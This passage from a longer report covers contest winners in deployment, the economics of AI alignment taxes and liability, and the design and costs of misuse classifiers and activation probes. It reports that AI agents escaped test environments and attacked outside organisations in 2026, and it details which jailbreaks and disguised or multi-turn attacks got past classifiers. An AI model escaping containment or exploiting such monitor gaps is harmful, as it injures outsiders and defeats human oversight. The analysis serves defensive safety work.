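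The time limit also changed how entrants worked. The first model built by Ashish Kumar, who came third, took about 105 minutes to process the test images. Converting it to run on OpenVINO, software that speeds up models on ordinary processors, cut this to 30 minutes. He used the time saved to run a larger model on more detailed images, which improved his score. Without a limit, he would have had little reason to make the conversion, and NASA's engineers might have had to do it later.

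However, limits cannot make a hard problem solvable. In the contest's other track, entrants had to work out how the camera had moved between images. Always predicting no movement would have given an error of 2.0, and the winner only reduced this to 1.90. All the contest images were simulated, so even the successful detectors still needed testing on real ones.

### Winners in use, and how often it happens

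DrivenData, which ran the Pose Bowl, has organised contests for more than a decade. Lipstein, a co-founder, describes several other winning entries that people now use.

- **Geomagnetic storms.** The US weather and ocean agency NOAA wanted to forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, which can disrupt satellite navigation and power lines. An ensemble of the top entries had 30% less error than the existing benchmark model. NOAA worked with one of the winners to build an ensemble of the top two into its own geomagnetic model, and publishes the predictions in real time.
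- **Wildlife videos.** The best entry in another contest identified animals in footage from automatic cameras with over 95% accuracy. DrivenData worked with its author and conservation groups to simplify it into Zamba, a software package and website that needs no programming. Zamba has more than 350 users and has processed over a million images and videos.
- **Toxic algae.** DrivenData's engineers combined and simplified winning methods for detecting harmful algae in satellite images. The resulting tool, CyFi, runs from a single command and is meant for the people who monitor lakes and reservoirs.
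- **Beluga whales.** The conservation group Wild Me deployed a winning method that recognises individual whales in aerial photographs, and then extended it to dolphins and lions.

NOAA's case shows that deployers can sometimes use ensembles. Its ensemble had two models, compared with the hundreds that won the Netflix Prize, and one forecast can serve everyone, whereas Netflix needed separate predictions for each customer. In all four cases, an organisation took on the engineering after the contest. Lipstein advises organisers to plan for this work before they know the results and to set realistic limits on the code.

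Other contests mattered more for the investment or data they produced than for the winning code. A contest on identifying fish caught at sea led companies to invest in the technology. Another, on mapping buildings in African cities, supplied training data for a later model that the World Health Organization helped deploy for use in emergencies.

Lipstein has an interest in showing that contests lead to useful products, and he chose the examples. He calls deployment the biggest category of outcome and acknowledges that sometimes nothing happens after a contest, but he doesn't count either. His account is good evidence that winners can reach users, but it can't be used to estimate what share do. Measuring that share would require listing all of an organiser's contests and checking, some years after each one, whether anyone was still running the winning method.

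## Work out what a safety technique costs a lab and who gains

An AI lab can put a safety technique through the same checks as any other method, but those checks don't cover who benefits. Netflix kept most of the benefit of better recommendations, whereas much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who don't pay the lab. A technique can therefore pass every check and still lose money for the lab that adopts it.

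### Three kinds of alignment tax

Aligning an AI system means making it do what its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is any performance lost, or extra money or time spent, in making a system safe. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, a company has no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the company has to choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, real cases probably fall somewhere in between.

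Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate the model's answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

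Researchers had usually measured the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores, which is hard to compare with a cost in dollars. Leike proposed measuring it as the extra computation the aligned model needs to make up that drop. If the model needs T% more computation when answering requests, the tax is T%.

His examples use best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring step picks the best. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every request to match the unaligned model's single answer, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, the model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%, but his own definition gives 30%. For 100 tasks, the unaligned model writes 100 answers. The aligned model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, making 130. Leike's figure also counts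 the answer that the model would have written anyway. In general,

T = 100 × f × (n − 1)

where f is the fraction of tasks that need n answers. The formula leaves out the computation spent on scoring the answers, so the true tax is a little higher.

Extra computation cannot make up for every loss a safeguard causes. If the safeguard blocks a harmless request, generating more answers won't help the user, so a lab has to record the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests blocked) separately.

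A performance tax measured in computation raises c, the cost of answering one request in the yearly cost formula given earlier. Most of the development tax belongs in B, the one-off cost of building a reliable service. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built from. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size, so a technique can cost a lab with small models proportionally more than a lab with large ones.

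The yearly cost formula leaves out delay. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, 30 days of safety work before release would postpone $150 million in sales, and the lab would lose whatever part of that customers spent elsewhere. Leike reported that OpenAI's alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but that reusing data and code later cut this to about three months.

### How much tax a lab can afford depends on its rivals

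Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a cheaper one. His evidence was suggestive at best. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both rivals attracted more users, but Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. OpenAI has since spent up to 16% of computation on safety reasoning, so a lab will sometimes accept a tax above 10%.

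Leike's taxes compare an aligned model with an unaligned version of itself, whereas Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) compares a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready no later. The two sets of terms overlap, but the same tax can leave one lab competitive and another uncompetitive. If each spends three months on safety, a lab that was four months ahead can still release first, while a lab that was level with its rivals would release three months after them.

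Which kind of competitiveness matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo sketched three scenarios for who or what would come to control the future:

| Scenario | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| One lab's system suddenly improves so fast that its owner can overpower everyone else | Date. A project with a system twice as capable at half the price would lose if it finished 100 days later |
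| AI systems gradually take over the economy across several decades | Cost and performance |
| Powerful factions spend almost a decade outmanoeuvring one another with AI advisers | Performance |

A safety proposal could work in one scenario and fail in another. For example, Kokotajlo expected that training AI systems to avoid large effects on the world would be cheap and fairly quick. Such systems might sell well in a gradually changing economy, but they would be poor advisers in a struggle between factions, where an adviser is useful only if it has a large effect. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", meant to show how to use the distinctions.

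He worried that developers of unaligned systems could always gain an advantage by acting less ethically. He argued that a small advantage would matter only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense.

Some uses of AI face much less competition. Leike pointed out that a lab using AI for alignment research isn't competing to sell the results, so it can accept a very large performance tax. Suppose the computing for that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the new model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a lab might still be willing to pay. Delay would remain a problem, because alignment research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

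### Who gets the benefit, and when

Netflix could test a new recommender on some members and soon see whether they watched more. A lab can measure the drawbacks of a safety technique just as quickly, because slower answers, larger computing bills and complaints about refusals all appear within days. But the main benefit is often preventing a rare accident or attack, which no daily test can show.

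Suppose a technique lowers a lab's chance of a serious incident from 2% a year to 1%. To confirm this by counting incidents, researchers would need a combined total of about 1,200 years of operation from labs with the technique, and the same from labs without it, before the difference reached two standard errors. Labs therefore have to rely on offline scores, such as the share of known attacks that the technique stops. Those scores can be very misleading, as they were for the winner of the 2017 contest for defences against manipulated images.

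The harm also falls largely on outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Better containment would have protected those organisations, but the labs would have had to pay for it.

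### The lab's decision as an inequality

A lab that considers only its own finances should adopt a technique if

Δp × (L + s × H) + F + G > C

Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of a serious incident. L is the lab's own loss from an incident, including repairs and departing customers, and H is the harm to everyone else. The share of H that the lab expects to have to pay is s, which allows for the chance that nobody sues or that the lab wins. F is the yearly reduction in expected fines, G is any other gain, such as extra sales, and C is the yearly cost of all three alignment taxes. For society as a whole, the technique is worthwhile if

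Δp × (L + H) + G > C

A technique costs a hypothetical lab $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an incident by one percentage point. An incident would cost the lab $500 million and outsiders $10 billion. The expected yearly benefit to society is 1% of $10.5 billion, or $105 million, which is well above the technique's cost. If the lab faces no fines or legal claims and gains no extra sales, its own expected benefit is only 1% of $500 million, or $5 million.

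The table shows what would change its decision.

| Situation | Lab's yearly benefit | Lab's yearly cost | Worth adopting for the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal pressure | $5m | $40m | No |
| Lab pays 20% of outsiders' losses | $25m | $40m | No |
| Lab pays 50% of outsiders' losses | $55m | $40m | Yes |
| Technique cuts the yearly chance of a $600m fine by 6 points | $41m | $40m | Barely |
| Engineers make the technique ten times cheaper | $5m | $4m | Yes |
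| Lab pays 20% of outsiders' losses, and all rivals must adopt the technique too | $25m | $15m | Yes |

The last row assumes that $25 million of the original cost came from customers leaving for rivals without the safeguard. If every lab has to use it, customers no longer have that reason to leave, so a modest amount of liability is enough.

Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a technique removes a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected benefit to society is $100 million a year. A lab worth $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion, so it can expect to save at most $2 million a year, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage.

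Δp is the hardest number to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, so two honest experts might give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. If the estimate were 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the technique in the example would be a poor investment even for society. A lab that doesn't want to pay for the technique can easily choose the lower estimate.

### What the law adds in 2026

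Fines and lawsuits can both make a lab pay for harm to outsiders. A regulator can fine a lab for a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong, whereas a lawsuit usually follows an injury and its outcome is harder to predict.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can also inspect models and restrict their sale, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

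The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the law, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the breach must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so a lab has a financial reason to keep records of its safety work even if it has never had an incident. For the invented lab, the maximum is the $600 million in the table. An actual fine could be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can change the amount.

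The Commission's first test of these powers concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office's first requests to developers of advanced models asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two labs' replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

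Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that they could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, F could be close to zero for safeguards that a lab uses only in internal tests, even if the fine for a released product is large.

California took the other route when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments and training. Testers can have a good reason to do this, because they need to find out what a model can do,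 but the test environment then has to contain whatever the model does. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, but it made those changes before Bonta sued, so they are not evidence that the lawsuit worked.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, which would hardly affect a large lab's decision. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney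 General Rob Bonta has also asked for a court order changing how OpenAI works and for the surrender of profits from the practices he objects to. Either could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists both negligence and strict liability among Florida's claims. A company is liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, so a lab may find it hard to defend leaving out a safeguard that its rivals use. Under strict liability, a company can be made to pay however careful it was. Court decisions in these cases may eventually show how large s is for AI companies, but until then a lab can only guess.

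### Which safety research companies have reason to do

The same incentives also affect which techniques labs develop. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of research. For each kind, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

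| Kind of research | Papers | A main incentive or obstacle for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful, often quickly |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models, but few customers notice it |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets companies sell to users with more at stake |
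| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Limiting them could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers could open new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Slow to pay off, and early systems would probably be less capable |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
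| Model organisms (small models deliberately made to misbehave) | 1 | May alarm the public and increase legal risk |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little publicity value, but could make risky models deployable |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design unless governments, charities or universities supported the work. They expected somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

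They note that a company that has shown in its own experiments how its product could fail may be more likely to lose a negligence case, because it knew of the danger. Raising s therefore gives a lab more reason to adopt known safeguards but may give it less reason to look for unknown problems.

The number of papers is an imperfect measure of effort. Companies may keep robustness research secret so that attackers can't learn from it, and may withhold anything that would help competitors. Delaney and colleagues found no papers specifically on the safety of interacting systems, but noted that their search missed relevant work by DeepMind. A company may also publish a method without using it.

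A later and broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once products are in use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

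Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm done by its own product. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that such work will always struggle to compete within companies against projects that more obviously make money. But universities' share was only 6%, even though they have no products to protect. They probably neglect this work largely because they lack data, as companies hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to those records, and suggest that companies may need legal protection before they agree.

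### Lower the tax or get someone to pay it

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed ways to reduce the alignment tax in his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax* summarises his distinction between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it.

Researchers can reduce the tax by making existing kinds of AI easier to align, or by speeding up work on kinds that are already easier to align. Both lower C in the inequality. The methods for shrinking contest winners can also lower it, since distilling an expensive safeguard may keep most of its protection. In the invented example, the lab was persuaded by a tenfold cut in cost, without a court or regulator stepping in.

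Getting labs to accept the alignment tax means persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. A lab that accepts it alone may lose customers, which is why Leike thought companies in a highly competitive market could not afford a large tax unless someone enforced common standards. Rules that bind every lab give each one more reason to comply, because they add fines for refusing and remove the advantage of doing so.

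The two approaches help each other. A regulator will find it easier to require a safeguard that adds 1% to a lab's computing than one that doubles it. A lab that must use a safeguard has a strong reason to reduce the computing it needs.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some techniques need neither approach because G alone is greater than C. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, but it also made models much better at doing what users asked. Leike called such cases negative taxes, and said that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to models of similar size that were not. Anyone promoting a new technique should look for such benefits, because a lab can measure them in ordinary product tests without estimating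 the chance of a disaster.

Labs may choose techniques for those benefits and neglect protection that customers don't notice. Suppose the invented lab can also buy a simple filter for $1 million a year that lowers the chance of an incident by 0.3 points. The filter saves the lab an expected $1.5 million, so it is a good investment, while the $40 million technique is not. But society's net benefit is about $30 million from the filter and $65 million from the expensive technique. A lab following its own interests would buy only the filter and might then describe the problem as solved.

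Delaney and colleagues expected something similar in research on human feedback. They thought companies would favour ready-to-use methods over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. They also warned that companies might design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. A lab could then claim a large Δp for a cheap technique without having achieved it.

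Leike expected training on human ratings to fail once models did tasks that people struggle to check, because it depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Making today's training cheaper and faster would not solve that problem. He expected labs to need AI systems that help people evaluate answers, and the tools to do this well were still in development.

A safety technique that needs few resources isn't necessarily shallow, and one that needs many can still fail. A lab can compare the two by testing them against opponents who know how they work and on tasks where human raters are known to make mistakes. If the less demanding technique loses its advantage in these tests, the lab should keep developing the more demanding one while using the other, because the tools may take longer to build than the time left before the next model.

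## Misuse classifiers: how a costly safeguard became cheap enough to run on all traffic

A misuse classifier is a model that reads requests or answers and flags those that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. AI companies also train their main models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past this training. A classifier gives the company another chance to stop a harmful answer. However, it has to check all the harmless traffic too, so even a small cost or error rate per request adds up. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did well in testing but were expensive to run, and within a year the company had cut that cost by more than 95%.

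### How the 2025 classifiers worked

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Anthropic built the classifiers in four steps.

1. **Write the rules.** They list harmless topics as well as harmful ones, because a classifier that sees only harmful examples tends to block too much.
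2. **Generate examples.** A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category.
3. **Vary the examples.** Software translates and rewords them, and a language model adds new attempts to get past safeguards.
4. **Train two classifiers.** The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

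Because the classifier checks each token as the model writes it, a chat service can show the answer as it is being written. A classifier that needed the finished text would make every user wait. The written rules also make updates easier, because engineers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples, without collecting and labeling any by hand.

On a sample of prompts from human testers, a Claude model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

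### The tested version and the affordable version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing. One report looked like a success until Anthropic traced it to a software bug that let users keep reading an answer after the classifier had flagged it. The surrounding software mattered as much as the method, as it did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

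The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it useless as a product.

The figures people usually quote, 23.7% more computation and 0.38 percentage points more refusals, are for a later version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. For this version, Anthropic based the classifiers on a smaller model, expanded the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds, and it tested the result with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. So no single version had both withstood 3,000 hours of human testing and added only 0.38 points to refusals.

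In February 2025, the public then had a week to attack a demonstration system covering chemical weapons. The 339 people who got it to answer at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

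The refusal figure was also imprecise. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Refusals also rose more for questions about chemistry. If chemists accounted for 1% of conversations and half of the extra refusals, the system would refuse an additional 19% of their conversations, though the average user would hardly notice.

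In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its January 2026 announcement of a redesign, Anthropic acknowledged that the extra computation made the models more expensive to use and that the extra refusals frustrated users.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, but some answers look harmless until they are read with the request. Anthropic therefore first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In human testing, the new classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

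### A cascade, and what it costs

To bring the cost down, Anthropic used a cascade: a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂ and the cheap one passes on a fraction p, then N exchanges cost N × c₁ for the first stage and p × N × c₂ for the second. Dividing by N gives the average cost of an exchange:

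cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first-stage model was about a third the size of the second. If it also cost a third as much and passed on 10% of exchanges, the average cost would be

c₂/3 + 0.1 × c₂ = 0.433 × c₂

This costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of the remaining cost, so even if it never passed anything to the expensive classifier, the total would fall by only another 23%. Saving much more would require a cheaper first stage.

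A cascade can also reduce false refusals. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can use a low threshold for flagging exchanges. If it flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage refuses 0.4% of those, the cascade refuses only 0.04% of harmless exchanges. But the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade stops about 93%.

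### Linear probes

The next step made the first stage almost free. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. The model needs them to write its answer, so they exist whether or not anyone checks them. Activation probes read these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

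zₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here hₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability of harm, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

A single odd token could stop a harmless answer, so Anthropic trained the probe on the average score of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

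Suppose one token in a chemistry lesson scores 6 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. By itself, that token gives a probability of harm above 99%, but the average over all 16 is −1.5, which gives 18%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the probability would be 88%. The probe therefore responds to sustained evidence and mostly ignores isolated spikes. In live use, Anthropic replaced the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

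Training had to deal with another problem. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect the innocent part. Anthropic weighted the error at each token by

ωₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless get very little weight, so it can go on treating an innocent opening as innocent. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, and training corrects it strongly. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both.

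For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human testers, the probe stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so Anthropic did not let it refuse anything alone. The probe screens all traffic, and when its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is

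z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, or a 77% probability of harm. Combining them works for the same reason blending worked in the Netflix Prize. The probe uses activations and the classifier uses text, and their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. When Anthropic compared different combinations, it chose the weights on the same exchanges it used for scoring, which makes the results look better than they should. This bias seems small, since equal weights did nearly as well.

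### What the redesign achieved

Anthropic measured four systems, including its reconstruction of the 2025 design. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of requests refused | Refusals per million requests |
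|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 500 |

The cost formula explains the last saving well. The final system passed about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage, and its first stage adds almost no cost, so the average cost is about 0.055 × c₂. The earlier cascade's average cost was 0.433 × c₂, or 7.9 times as much, and the measured costs, 27.8 and 3.5, differ by the same factor. Both rows of the table imply that running the second-stage classifier on all traffic would cost about 64, compared with 150 for the original exchange classifier. The total saving therefore seems to have come from a cheaper classifier (150 to 64), the cascade (64 to 28) and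 the probe (28 to 3.5).

Anthropic reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as serving Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%. Anthropic's reconstruction of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% on live traffic, and compared with that, the drop is 32%. The last step raised the rate by 0.014 percentage points, which Anthropic accepted in return for the eightfold saving.

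Even these rates are not perfectly comparable, because they come from different periods. The final system's rate is from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it judged real traffic without affecting what users saw. The rates also count every refused request, some of which may have been harmful, so the false refusal rates could be lower.

The evidence for greater safety is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The final system's vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were only as safe as the old design, testers would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test between systems, raising the top reward to $35,000 and replacing four of the eight questions. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, so there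 is no sign that the cheaper system is less safe.

### Why Google's probes failed on long inputs

Google DeepMind faced the same cost problem with Gemini, its main language model, and also turned to probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to classify because they closely resemble requests that programmers and security staff make in their everyday work.

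The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. A basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a short harmful passage has little effect on a long prompt's score. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1, a prompt of 1,000 tokens averages 0.1, just enough to flag it. A prompt of 900,000 tokens averages −0.999, and the probe passes it as harmless.

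An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still takes an average, and it failed too. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum in a design they call MultiMax:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the list of activations at token j after a small neural network has processed them. Each vₕ is a list of learned weights, called a head, that can respond to one kind of evidence. The probe finds each head's highest score anywhere in the input and adds these maximums. In the example, the highest score is 10 however long the prompt is.

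But a maximum is also more likely to pick out a misleading token when a harmless prompt is long. As a compromise, the researchers used a rolling probe for most of their later tests. It calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
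| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect everyone else. Counting missed attacks only a fifth as heavily reduced the rolling probe's false alarms on short coding prompts from 0.7% to 0.2%, but increased the share of short attacks it missed from 9% to 17%.

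As the table shows, an attention probe can handle long inputs if it has trained on them. But this training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers could have afforded it once, but they wanted to try many designs. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to generate and test about 2,500 probes. It independently arrived at designs similar to MultiMax, and its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%. The probes improved less on the final tests than on the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, partly because some designs had scored well by luck, as can happen on any leaderboard.

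### When to ask the larger model

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Gemini's can both pass and flag prompts using the probe alone. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper threshold. Only prompts with scores between the two go to a language model for a decision.

Kramár and colleagues give several cost figures, which belong to different settings:

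- **Probe alone.** It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. The researchers describe its accuracy as better than the language models', but their main results put Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly ahead, and the margins of error are wide. It is safer to call the two comparable.
- **Probe and Flash, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost.** This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the relative cost is about equal to the share of prompts passed on, so this setting probably sends Flash around 2% of them.
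- **Probe and Flash, at the lowest error.** The main text reports that this setting sends Flash 8% of prompts, which would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. An appendix puts the share at about 3%.

Sending Flash more prompts than this raised the cost and made the results less accurate, because the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe was confident.

### What the probes still miss

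Attacks spread over several messages and disguised requests were harder to detect than long inputs. The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, perhaps because its training data included only 41 such conversations. When a language model rewrote harmful requests to make them less obvious, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A company that uses these probes therefore needs other protection too, such as watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger them.

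False alarms were also common for legitimate security workers. The rolling probe flagged 7% of harmless questions about security, and Flash flagged 14%. The study covered only user messages, so it doesn't show how well a probe would catch a harmful answer while the model is writing it.

Google nevertheless uses probes to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this deployment, though the deployed probes may differ from the ones they tested. The probes' weaknesses are easier to accept because they take little compute to run.

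### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

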